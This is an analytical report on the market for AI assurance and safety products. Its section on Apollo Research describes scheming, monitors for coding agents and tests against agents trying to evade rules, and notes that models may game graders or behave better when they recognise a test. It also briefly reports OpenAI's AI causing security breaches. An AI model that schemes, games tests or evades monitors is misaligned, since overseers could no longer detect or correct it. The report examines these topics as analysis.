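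Members of the public in the focus groups worried about a limited range of risks, mainly physical or psychological harm and job losses, and judged products by familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks. DSIT concludes that consumers' purchases give businesses no clear signal about which risks matter. A company worried about its reputation may therefore care more about having a certificate than about the quality of the testing behind it. The company also can't easily judge that quality, because the UK has no system for checking whether assurance tools work. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum review which found that 38% of the AI governance tools it examined either mentioned, recommended or used faulty metrics that could cause harm.

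Gartner surveyed 360 organisations in the second quarter of 2025 and found that those with AI governance platforms were 3.4 times as likely to achieve "high effectiveness" in AI governance. The announcement does not define high effectiveness. Companies that take governance seriously are probably more likely both to buy a platform and to do well without one, so the survey cannot show how much the platforms themselves helped.

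Gartner also projects that effective governance technology could cut regulatory expenses by 20%. A platform would pay for itself from that saving alone only if the buyer's regulatory expenses were at least five times its price. This might be true of a bank operating in 30 countries, but probably not of a small company with one chatbot.

Some newer buyers want assurance because investors now ask for assurance evidence before they put money into a firm, according to *One year on* from techUK, the trade association for British technology companies. techUK adds that the industry still has no agreed competency framework or professional body to set standards, so these investors cannot easily tell a good assessor from a poor one.

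### Demand in defence and security

Armed forces and police have strong reasons to want reliable AI, because an error can kill someone or send an innocent person to prison. Karner and colleagues, writing for the Alan Turing Institute, interviewed 15 people from the UK government and its suppliers between August and October 2025 to find out why these organisations do or do not buy assurance from outside firms. The sample is small, and some interviewees sell assurance, but the interviews explain buyers' behaviour in more detail than a large survey can.

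The interviewees wanted outside help mainly because their organisations lacked specialists, money and time. They also wanted an independent check on vendors' claims. The police, for example, had the National Physical Laboratory test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias. Some interviewees thought hiring a tester would cost less than building and running their own facilities.

Several things stop this need from turning into sales. Without certificates or agreed standards, officials cannot tell which suppliers are good, and many don't know what evidence to ask for. "Assurance" may mean a narrow technical test to one official and a complete compliance process to another. Some officials see assurance as box-ticking, and others assume that any system the government has bought must already have passed its checks.

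Procurement is also slow. The armed forces will not receive much of their funding for autonomous systems until 2027, and one interviewee warned that buying AI models the same way as tanks would produce "one model a decade". Secrecy limits the choice of suppliers, because the work often requires security clearance. Police organisations that cannot describe their needs openly tend to return to the same few vetted companies.

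Organisations with the most expertise often test AI themselves. British intelligence agencies adopted AI before there was much of an assurance industry, so they built their own testing processes and now use outside tools only for specialised tasks. Some officials consider outside products riskier than their own. These agencies care a great deal about safety, but they spend mostly on their own staff.

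Suppliers also may not offer what buyers need. Interviewees said that assurance companies concentrate on the most advanced AI models, while organisations use many other kinds of AI. Short contracts also give companies little reason to develop a product, since the customer may drop it after a pilot. A start-up that builds tests for the most capable models could struggle to find a customer in defence, even if many people there are concerned about AI.

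### What consumers would pay for privacy

A choice experiment asks people to choose between products that differ in price and other features, to estimate what they would give up for protection. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports one run in June 2026 with 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Zou, who works at the company Profound, recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

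Each participant made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied at random in monthly price and in three other respects: whether people at the company reviewed users' conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou then estimated how strongly each feature and each extra dollar affected the choices. Dividing the effect of a feature by the effect of a dollar gives its value:

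value of a feature = effect of the feature on choice / effect of $1 on choice

| Feature | Average value per month | Increase in the chance of choosing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | 11.6 percentage points |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 6.7 points |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 3.1 points |

Participants valued privacy more when the task was sensitive. They valued avoiding human review at $9.45 a month for tasks they did not consider sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. For avoiding training, the figures were $2.42 and $4.35. The most concerned users valued avoiding human review at more than $15.

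The feature that buyers valued most, a promise that no person will read their conversations, could make the product less safe for everyone else. Some safety work depends on people reading conversations, so a developer that made this promise might attract customers but would find it harder to investigate misuse or check its automated filters.

A seller could not simply add $11.20 to its price, because Zou's model implies that at that surcharge about half of customers would choose an otherwise identical, cheaper plan without the guarantee. Zou left out the cases in which participants chose neither plan, so the values describe people who had already decided to take one. In 38% of choices, participants named price as their main reason.

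### Why people buy less than they say

More than 80% of Zou's participants were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. One explanation is that people spend hypothetical money more freely than their own. Zou describes the dollar figures as relative values, not market prices.

Ignorance of training policies probably matters too, since about 60% of participants did not know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations. The experiment showed them each plan's policy, so it measured informed choices, while real customers often make no comparison at all. Participants who knew their developer's policy used on average 0.34 more protective tools, such as temporary chats or deleted histories, than otherwise similar participants who did not. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated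 with only 0.17 more tools. But people who already want to protect themselves may be more likely to look up the policy, so better information might have a smaller effect than these figures suggest.

Pricing experiments can use real payments instead of hypothetical ones. *PRISM-X* (2026), which studies personalised AI models, asked participants for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Participants who had bid at least the cost of providing that assistant paid that cost and got access. Those who had bid less paid nothing and got no access.

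This gives participants a reason to bid honestly. Suppose a subscription is worth $5 to someone and costs $4 to provide. If they bid $3, they would miss out on a good deal. If it cost $6 and they bid $7, they would pay more than it was worth to them. *PRISM-X* did not test safety features, but researchers could use the same method to sell one assistant with a privacy guarantee and another without it.

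Worry may also be a poor predictor of who will buy. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, measured separately whether people would pay and how much. Respondents with greater privacy concerns were not significantly more likely to pay, but among those willing to make a one-time payment, they offered somewhat more. Greater trust in AI was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee. If this pattern holds for actual purchases, protective features may lead existing customers to pay more without attracting many of the people who worry most.

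Trust does not guarantee market share either. Among participants in Zou's survey who ranked both assistants, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Claude for only 7%. Of Claude's users, 76% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but did not use it. The survey does not show whether using Claude increases trust in it or whether people who already trust it are more likely to choose it.

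### Preferences about fairness

Fairness is harder to price than privacy because the buyer often is not the person at risk. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a choice experiment that compared the appeal of 11 ethical principles in medical, financial and educational uses of AI, with 829 participants in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Overall, participants favoured privacy, fairness and transparency, and cared least about sustainability and solidarity. The experiment only compared principles with each other, so it does not show how much anyone would pay for a fairer system.

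The averages also hide a large group with little interest in the subject. Carroll and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by their pattern of choices. The largest group, 47% of participants, which they call "ethically disengaged", showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. Carroll and colleagues conclude that companies could win some customers with ethical features, but that regulation may protect this group better.

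People may have strong preferences about AI products but be in no position to buy them. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) asks participants to choose, as applicants, between pairs of hiring systems. The systems differ in whether a human makes the final decision, whether applicants get an explanation, and whether the system wrongly rejects 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. These choices directly measure how people trade fair procedure against accuracy. But the applicants who risk being wrongly rejected cannot buy the fairer system themselves, because that purchase is up to the employer.

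## Venture deals, acquisitions and founders' accounts

In the third quarter of 2026, AI security companies accounted for more than a third of American seed deals in cybersecurity (a seed deal is usually a start-up's first large investment). Most of these companies were developing ways to secure AI agents. *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026) reports the figure from the investment firm DataTribe. DataTribe also found that the number of cybersecurity seed deals had fallen for two quarters in a row.

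### Deals by product

The table groups some larger funding rounds and a few smaller ones by what each company mainly sells. Several figures come from *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026). Rounds after the seed stage are labelled with letters, starting with Series A.

| Main product | Company | Round | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime security | HiddenLayer | $100m Series B | September 2026 |
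| Runtime security | Straiker | $64m Series A | June 2026 |
| Runtime security | Pillar Security | $9m seed | April 2025 |
| Control of AI use | Harmonic Security | $50m Series B | October 2026 |
| Control of AI use | Reco | $30m Series B | February 2026 |
| Control of AI use | Aurascape | $50m | April 2025 |
| Interpretability | Goodfire | $150m Series B | Early 2026 |
| Interpretability | Goodfire | $50m Series A | 2025 |
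| Model evaluation and agent monitoring | Apollo Research | Seed, amount undisclosed | January 2026 |

Runtime security software monitors an AI system while it works and blocks attacks such as prompt injection. HiddenLayer (2026) announced that its funding round would "advance trustworthy AI". Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, describes a narrower purpose, securing AI coding agents. Established security firms also benefit from interest in agents. Obsidian Security, which protects the online software that businesses subscribe to, raised money in August at a $1.1 billion valuation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Obsidian Security hits a $1.1bn valuation as AI reshapes the threat*, links the round to demand for securing agents inside that software.

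Harmonic Security helps companies oversee how employees use AI. More than 100 companies use its product, according to *Harmonic Security raises USD $50 million in Series B* (Lagonsin, 2026). Small language models read each exchange in context to distinguish a developer who mentions a database's structure from an employee who pastes in a working password. For some customers of Anthropic's business service, the software also gives the security team access to what employees wrote to Claude, so protecting a company's data can reduce its workers' privacy.

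None of the companies in the table mainly sells bias or fairness audits. The absence of such companies doesn't prove that lenders and employers refuse to pay for audits, because reports on security start-ups would naturally leave auditors out, and an auditor that works like a consultancy needs less capital than a software company. But these deals are not evidence that investors expect a large market for AI ethics products.

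### Funding, revenue and renewals

A venture deal is weak evidence of lasting demand for a company's product, because an investor can sensibly back a company that will probably fail. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten start-ups, expecting one to return $300 million and the other nine to return nothing. The fund expects to triple its money, even though it thinks each company has only a one-in-ten chance of finding a lasting market.

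Later rounds are better evidence of customer demand than seed rounds because investors expect more sales before they invest. Zorz reports that a company used to need about $1 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, before a Series A. DataTribe now puts the figure for a strong Series A closer to $3 million. Across all industries, the number of seed deals has grown since early 2025 while the number of Series A deals has hardly changed. Many of the new AI security companies may therefore run out of money before they can show that customers want their products.

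Even a customer count isn't enough to estimate revenue without prices. Harmonic has more than 90 employees. If each costs $200,000 a year, including office space and computing, its staff cost about $18 million a year, and 100 customers would each have to pay $180,000 a year to cover that. Some large companies might pay that much, but Harmonic has not said what its customers pay, and its $50 million funding round lets it keep hiring before sales cover its costs.

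HiddenLayer's recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in a year and reached tens of millions of dollars, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *AI安全市场爆发式增长 HiddenLayer获1亿美元融资* (2026). Its largest customer groups are financial firms and large technology companies. It also sells to defence and intelligence agencies, and to a model provider with more than 700 million weekly users. When HiddenLayer raised its Series A three years earlier, people still doubted that attacks on AI would become common.

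But customers who joined in the past year accounted for more than 90% of that growth. Since revenue rose tenfold, nine-tenths of it is new, so these customers must supply at least 81% of the total. If they signed contracts for a year or longer, most have not yet had to decide whether to renew. Their purchases show that companies will pay to try runtime security, but it will take another year or two to learn how many keep it.

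In its latest round, Goodfire raised 50% more than HiddenLayer, although it named partners instead of publishing its revenue. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* mentions work with Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, and says the company is taking on "a few select design partners". Some of these partners may pay well, but Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation mostly reflects what investors think interpretability could become.

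### Acquisitions

In July 2026 the data security company Cyera announced a deal to buy Oasis Security for $1 billion, and two days later Okta, which manages logins for businesses, said it would buy Permiso. Zorz describes both as purchases of AI agent security. An agent needs an account and permission before it can read a file or issue a refund, so a company that already controls employees' access has a reason to control agents' access too. Identity security, the part of the security industry that manages this access, had seven acquisitions in the third quarter.

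A buyer like Okta can ask its existing customers what they want, so its decision to acquire a start-up is probably better informed than a seed investor's decision to fund one. The decision still relies on a forecast, and the buyer may also want the start-up's engineers or hope to keep them from a rival.

Acquisition can spread a safety product to many customers even if the start-up could never have supported itself, but it also gives control of the product to a company with other priorities. Justin Tibbs of Presidio, which resells security products, told Alspach that his team tries to identify start-ups with lasting products. Other start-ups offer a single feature that a larger vendor could add to its own package, much as Gartner expects large vendors to do with AI governance.

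### Two founders in search of customers

Andon Labs went through Y Combinator, a programme that invests in new companies and advises their founders. In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, Petersson recalls that the company's first idea failed. Three weeks after changing direction, the company had revenue, and raising money became easy. It still had no settled product, but it had found a customer it could build things for, largely through introductions from people in AI safety. It found a second large customer through Y Combinator's network.

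Andon sold mainly to researchers, and Petersson admits that there are few such customers and that academics have little money. Y Combinator tells founders that 100 devoted users are better than a million average ones, but that depends on the company later finding many more like the first 100. Petersson's answer is to charge more. Customers of an AI safety company often have no other supplier, so he expects them to bargain before they leave.

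This was enough to start a company, but it is weaker evidence of a near-term market, because Andon's first customer came through a community that wanted AI safety companies to succeed. Researchers may also pay from grants, in which case donations still support the supplier indirectly.

The founder of Mileva Security Labs, an Australian company, had worked on AI security for Australia's cyber intelligence agency and wanted to research the subject, warn organisations about the risks and train people to reduce them. The founder now calls starting the company "a really dumb decision". There was no grant funding for this work at the time, and the only evidence that the problem was real was classified.

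Most organisations had little interest in highly capable AI or long-term safety, but they wanted help with data privacy, compliance, governance and their reputations, especially once their IT and risk teams became responsible for AI systems they did not fully understand. Mileva now markets a course to cybersecurity teams as training in compliance and risk management. Participants train a model, build a system around it and see what happens when someone manipulates the system. The course also covers the dangers of much more advanced AI, and the founder says participants regularly finish it alarmed about those dangers.

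Those people chose a course on AI security, and the founder has a business reason to praise it, so their alarm may not be typical. Even so, Mileva found a way to teach AI safety to people whose employers would not have paid for a course on safety alone. The founder also says many of them see no obvious way to work on AI safety, because the jobs open to them are mostly in company security and compliance.

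### Apollo's monitor

Apollo Research began as a non-profit that studied scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own goals while appearing to follow its developers' wishes. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company that can weigh a public mission alongside its shareholders' returns. Apollo Research (2026) said it converted because demand for its research and tests was growing quickly and a non-profit would struggle to meet it.

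A month later, Apollo Research introduced Watcher, a monitor for coding agents, in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026). Watcher flags or blocks an agent's actions as they happen. A customer's security team sets rules that apply to every agent, and engineers adjust the rest for their own work, because a command that is normal on a test machine might be dangerous on a live system. Apollo based the default settings on tens of thousands of records of real coding agents, in which it found more than 40 recurring kinds of failure.

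Apollo Research's sales page, *Watcher*, hardly mentions scheming. It argues that much of the time companies lose to coding agents is lost when agents ignore instructions, edit the wrong files or break an engineer's setup, and that Watcher can catch both these mistakes and security problems. It also promises engineers fewer interruptions. *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*, a job advertisement aimed at people interested in doing good, describes Watcher as a security product that also tackles deception and attempts to undermine oversight. Apollo changed the emphasis to suit each audience, like the sellers who market one product as safety, security or governance.

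Watcher checks trillions of tokens a month for fast-growing start-ups and multinational companies, according to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*. This shows that companies use it, but a few large customers or free trials could produce that much text. Apollo has not published revenue or renewals.

Apollo has continued its research alongside the product. To find weaknesses, it has attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to approve or block their coding agents' actions, and it still publishes work on scheming. Donations still pay for some of its research and its governance work, so Apollo's history does not show that customers alone could support all of these activities.

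### Goodfire's changing product

Goodfire sells interpretability, which Apollo's customers would find harder to relate to than a monitor. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, the main product was Ember, a platform for looking inside AI models. By its next funding round, the company was describing a "model design environment" that also lets customers change how a model behaves and monitor it in use. Goodfire says it used interpretability during training to halve one language model's hallucination rate. It also looked inside a biological AI model and found a new group of biomarkers that may help detect Alzheimer's disease.

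After the announcement, TheManxLoiner asked in *TheManxLoiner's Shortform* how important the deal was, and Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, joined the discussion. When someone asked whether leading AI developers would be among Goodfire's main customers, McGrath called them "terrible customers" from a commercial point of view. He said any of them would want exclusive use of the technology, so a single deal would have to be enormous. That price would give the developer a strong reason to build the technology itself, and Goodfire could hardly help a developer install its technology without revealing how it worked.

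HiddenLayer's contract with a large model provider is consistent with this, because a security filter can run outside the model, while the techniques McGrath had in mind would change how a developer trains it. He thought Goodfire might sell developers monitoring tools, which avoid much of the problem.

The person who had questioned McGrath expected a developer to eventually buy all of Goodfire instead. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion, at least four times its valuation in its latest funding round. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

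OpenAI became more interested when it had an urgent problem of its own, which fits the economic models' prediction that firms pay for safety when they bear the cost of failure. A sale to OpenAI could also have left other developers without a supplier, since they might not have trusted an OpenAI-owned company with their models.

### The case for safety companies

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn defines AGI safety products as ones that make a profit and also make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safer. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He says each product should have a clear account of how it would help with AGI, and improving it for customers should also make the most advanced models safer. He thinks evaluation, agent monitoring, interpretability, red teaming and computer security can meet these conditions.

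Hobbhahn compares AI safety with solar power. Universities were the best place to work on solar cells while the science was holding them back, and companies became more useful once the problem was manufacturing them in large numbers. He thinks customer feedback is now as informative as traditional research in some parts of AI safety.

He thinks today's methods will carry over because he expects the first systems that can automate AI research to use the same basic design as current language models, with more training on long tasks and some advances in memory. If so, developers could adapt today's testing tools instead of starting again. Even if a future agent's reasoning became unreadable, a monitor could still check the code it wrote and the commands it ran. *The case for AGI safety products* accepts that its argument should not convince people who think safety depends mainly on theoretical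 breakthroughs.

Hobbhahn also expects a large market, because companies spend about 5–10% of their IT budgets on security. The same share of Gartner's 2026 forecast for AI software spending alone would be $23–45 billion, or 8 to 16 times its forecast for securing AI. Companies would have to change their habits a great deal to spend that much, and Hobbhahn acknowledges that spending could stay much lower if making AI safe proves easy.

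Hobbhahn expected that a safety organisation could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing in 2026 or 2027 to automate tests, monitoring and red teaming. He thinks investors can often supply such sums faster than grant-makers. Goodfire, a company with a safety aim, raised $150 million in one round, though it has to spend some of the money on building a business.

Mawby and Landes, writing for BlueDot Impact, put more weight on a company's position among the firms that handle an AI request. When someone pays by card, the card reader, payment processor, card network and bank all handle the transaction, and any of them can stop a fraud. A request to an AI application also passes through several companies' software, and each could add a safety check. Mawby and Landes argue that most AI use happens outside the leading developers, so a start-up can reach places where those developers' own researchers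 have little influence.

Venture investors put an estimated $190 billion into AI in 2025. One AI start-up, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety grant-makers give in a year. But investors meant most of this money for AI in general, and a safety start-up can raise only as much as investors think safety products will earn.

Mawby and Landes's historical examples have a similar weakness, because they involve companies that had already won customers with another product. Volvo sold cars before it gave away its patent on the three-point seat belt, and WhatsApp was already a popular messaging service when it gave billions of people encrypted messages. These examples show how fast a successful company can spread a safety measure, but a start-up that sells only safety has to persuade customers to pay for it. Mawby and Landes are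 more convincing when they argue that governments can more easily require a safeguard once companies can buy it.

Ralston argues that safety makes progress possible. About five billion passengers a year board aeroplanes without much thought because decades of work have made flying safe, and he expects trust to make people just as comfortable using AI. He asks whether AI safety companies can become lasting businesses and answers that "they must". This is a reason to want a market for AI safety, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

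Ralston's fund stands to gain if other investors agree with him. It owns stakes in Apollo, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and Lucid Computing, which proves to customers where their AI computations take place. It also backs Chimera Cybersecurity, which uses AI to protect small businesses from digital attacks but doesn't make any AI system safer. The other advocates have interests too, since Hobbhahn runs Apollo, Mawby is building an AI safety company and Landes helped start BlueDot's programme for founders. They know more about customers than most critics do, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among outsiders would be.

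All of them rely on the idea that safety can make a product more valuable. AI researchers call the extra cost of making a system safe an "alignment tax", and some supporters of safety start-ups speak of a negative tax when the work more than pays for itself. Suppose an engineer's time costs $100 an hour and a monitor saves each engineer three hours a month of repairing agents' mistakes. An employer with 200 engineers would save $60,000 a month, and would have reason to buy the monitor even if it knew nothing about AI scheming.

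### Drift towards what customers want

The same reasoning explains why a company might drift from its safety aim. If customers pay for saved time, a supplier will do better by saving more time than by catching a rare deception. Mawby and Landes concede that many start-ups with such an aim will turn to making AI more capable or to nearby markets that grow faster. They argue that this can be healthy, because a company that nobody pays may have chosen the wrong problem.

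Mileva's history supports only part of that reply. Customers' reactions showed the founder that the original sales pitch did not work, but not that the long-term dangers were unreal, since nobody paid or required the organisations that lost interest to prevent those dangers. A product can fail to sell because it is useless, or because most of its benefits go to people who aren't buying it.

Of the four companies, Goodfire moved furthest from where it started. Its tool was for understanding models, and now it is also used to reshape them and to make scientific discoveries, although McGrath would say that all of this serves the same science. Apollo extended its monitor to ordinary engineering mistakes but kept looking for deception. Mileva changed its marketing more than its teaching, and Andon had no fixed product to move away from.

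Apollo has tried to protect its aims through its board. It reserves one of the three current seats, and a second if the board grows to six, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, holds the first, though the other two directors could outvote him. Hobbhahn has also suggested paying researchers for six months while they find out whether their work could become a product. The money would become an investment if the work could become a product and a donation otherwise, so nobody would have to commit to a company before knowing what customers wanted.

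Ordinary companies might also build the same products anyway. Mawby and Landes answer that useful businesses often appear late. Companies had taken payments online since the 1990s, but Stripe, which made it easy for programmers to add payments to a website, started only in 2010. This answer is less persuasive for agent monitoring, because HiddenLayer is now spending part of its $100 million on securing coding agents. Apollo can still add something if Watcher catches deception that security companies don't look for, but Apollo has not yet published a comparison.

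### Whether today's methods will carry over

Watcher's customers can test a new rule by checking whether it would have caught last month's failures. This is a good way to improve a monitor for familiar mistakes, but last month's records don't include kinds of failure that no agent has yet produced. Apollo also recommends testing the rules against an agent that deliberately tries to get around them. This is closer to the danger from more capable AI, though the test agent may be less clever than later ones.

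Apollo's own research gives reasons to doubt monitoring tools. In September 2026 Hobbhahn told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. Apollo Research notes that visible misbehaviour is becoming rarer in the most advanced models. This could mean that the models are better aligned, or that they have learned what their graders reward. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. A monitor could then detect fewer problems each month while the most important ones became harder to see.

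Some of what Apollo learns will probably still be useful. Its attacks on OpenAI's system uncovered weaknesses that the two companies are working to fix, and led Apollo to seek deeper and more lasting access to developers' systems. Access controls should carry over too. Apollo considers monitoring its strongest case for such transfer, but Hobbhahn has acknowledged that this has not yet been confirmed in practice.

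Goodfire's critics fear that its product could do harm if a developer uses it to find signs of deception in a model and then trains the model until the signs disappear. The model may stop deceiving people, or it may only stop showing those signs, and the developer could no longer rely on them to check the result. McGrath replied that he would support using such methods to train a potentially dangerous model only after someone had found a reliable way to keep the test separate from the training. A critic welcomed this but doubted that a company with commercial aims would judge the evidence fairly, and noted that Goodfire had asked employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. McGrath said these agreements were no longer part of its standard paperwork.

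### Making risky AI easier to use

Safer tools can lead customers to take more risks. Suppose a company's agents cause 10 accidents in every 1,000 hours of work, and a monitor cuts that to 5. If the company then runs its agents for 3,000 hours instead of 1,000, it will have 15 accidents instead of 10.

Sellers and investors expect safety products to increase the use of AI. Apollo hopes engineers will trust their agents enough to leave them running, and Harmonic's main investor praised its software for letting companies speed up their use of AI. Ralston writes that safety start-ups will make wider adoption possible as a side effect.

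A reader of Hobbhahn's post who was thinking of building monitors raised the same worry, and added that higher profits from AI could pay for developing more powerful models. Apollo replied that monitors would do little to advance the most capable AI, since hundreds of people at the leading developers already work on that full time. It saw little harm in other companies' programmers working faster.

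The answer is reasonable for one small supplier, but weaker if Hobbhahn is right that safety will become a huge industry, because such an industry could greatly affect how much companies use AI. Watcher prevents accidents if customers would have run the same agents without a monitor, but it may cause some if its protection persuades them to give agents access to live systems. Watcher already records which agents are running and what it has blocked, so Apollo and its customers could find out whether it prevents or causes accidents by comparing accidents and hours of unsupervised work before and after installing it.

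## Demand created by law, liability and insurance

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, so auditors won't have to persuade anyone that there is a problem, as Mileva and Apollo had to. But a developer that buys an audit because it is legally required may want only the required evidence, even if something else would make its models safer.

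### From a legal duty to a purchase

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The auditor checks whether the developer has met these requirements, including whether it has followed its own framework.

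The table compares this audit with a duty on deploying firms under the EU AI Act.

| | Annual audit (Illinois) | Keeping logs (EU AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Large frontier developers | Firms that deploy high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants |
| Duty | Hire an independent auditor every year | Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months |
| Evidence | A signed audit report | Logs that the firm can retrieve |
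| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Likely purchase | An audit by specialists | Storage, logging software or a governance platform |
| Start | January 2028 | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

The Illinois auditor must have experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the result. A testing company that had sold shares to a developer therefore could not audit that developer.

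Few companies meet both thresholds. If ten of them each paid $3 million a year, the audits would bring in $30 million, or about 1% of Gartner's 2026 forecast for securing AI. That revenue could support a few specialist firms, but not a large industry.

The European duty to keep logs covers many more companies, though each may need to buy very little. The European Commission's *Article 26* limits the duty to logs the firm controls, and lets banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Most mid-sized companies have rules for how long they keep records, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They often lack proof that the rules cover a particular AI system and that someone knows how to retrieve its logs. Either a governance platform or a careful employee with a spreadsheet can supply that proof.

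Suppliers that expected a rush of customers in August 2026 will have to wait, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The technical standards that companies need were late.

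The amended Act also exempts systems already in service by those dates unless their design later changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private employer that installs a hiring tool in 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never need to buy anything to meet the logging duty.

### Duties that a company can meet itself

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to write, follow and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three states' laws as very similar except for the Illinois audits. A developer's own staff can write a framework and publish it on the company's website. The Illinois law also requires a developer to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but the developer does not have to use any for that assessment.

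Many of the European duties also create work for employees. A firm that deploys a high-risk system must give a competent person the training and authority to oversee it. The IAPP warns that an organisational chart is not enough and recommends naming the reviewer, deciding when that person should intervene, and recording what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A consultant might help design this process, but most of the continuing cost is the reviewer's time.

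The 2026 amendments weakened one reason to buy outside training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

The same amendments gave AI providers a new reason to pay for safeguards, even if no customer asks for them. The women in Grok's images, for example, had no way to make xAI's customers pay for protection. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned providers from marketing AI systems that can foreseeably make realistic sexual images of people without their consent, unless reasonable and adequate protections are in place. These may include training a model to refuse such requests, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A provider can build all of these itself or buy some of them.

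### Fines and revenue

The maximum first fine in Illinois is $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, and 0.005%, or about 26 minutes of revenue, for one that takes in $20 billion. If an audit cost $3 million, a developer that cared only about the fine would save money by skipping its first audit. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the fine.

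Large developers will probably comply even though the fine is small, because they must publish the audit report and a missing one would be easy to notice. The fine could still matter if it drew the attention of customers or investors.

Under the rule in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, the maximum fine for breaching the duties on deploying firms is €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in revenue could therefore be fined €600 million. At €500 million in revenue, both limits come to €15 million. If a company of that size estimated a 1% chance of the maximum fine each year, its expected loss would be €150,000 a year. Gordon and Loeb's rule of thumb would justify spending at most about €55,000 a year on prevention, which is enough for modest software but not for a team of specialists. The size of real fines for missing logs is still unknown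 because no authority can impose them before the duty begins.

### What lawsuits have changed

Lawsuits can cost much more than these fines. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is 1,500 times the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois. The settlement gave developers a strong reason to buy licensed books. Doing so respects authors' rights but does not make a model's behaviour safer.

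Other cases have led companies to change their own products. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The next month OpenAI released parental controls that it had built itself, so no safety start-up gained a customer.

Firms that deploy AI can also be liable. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. The decision put the loss on the firm that deployed the chatbot, which matches the assumption in Tsoy's model, but a loss of C$800 gives a firm little reason to buy safety products unless the same error affects many passengers.

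AI-related lawsuits increased by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Patent claims made up 11.9% of cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and personal injury claims, including privacy violations, 10.2%. Much of the resulting spending may therefore go to lawyers and owners of data. The count doesn't show how many claimants won or what they received.

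### When nobody answers for the harm

Liability creates demand only if a victim can identify someone to blame and make them respond. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports. The database's editors had labelled 163 reports, covering 48 of the incidents, as responses from the companies or people responsible. Only five were official responses that directly acknowledged what had happened. The others mostly recorded reactions from victims and lawmakers, or comments that journalists or regulators had obtained from companies.

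Organisations were no more likely to respond when it was clear who was responsible. A single organisation had both developed and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a labelled response. When no regulation covered a harm to users, large technology companies tended to respond superficially or not at all. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but opened a formal investigation within a month when another of its products harmed an organisation.

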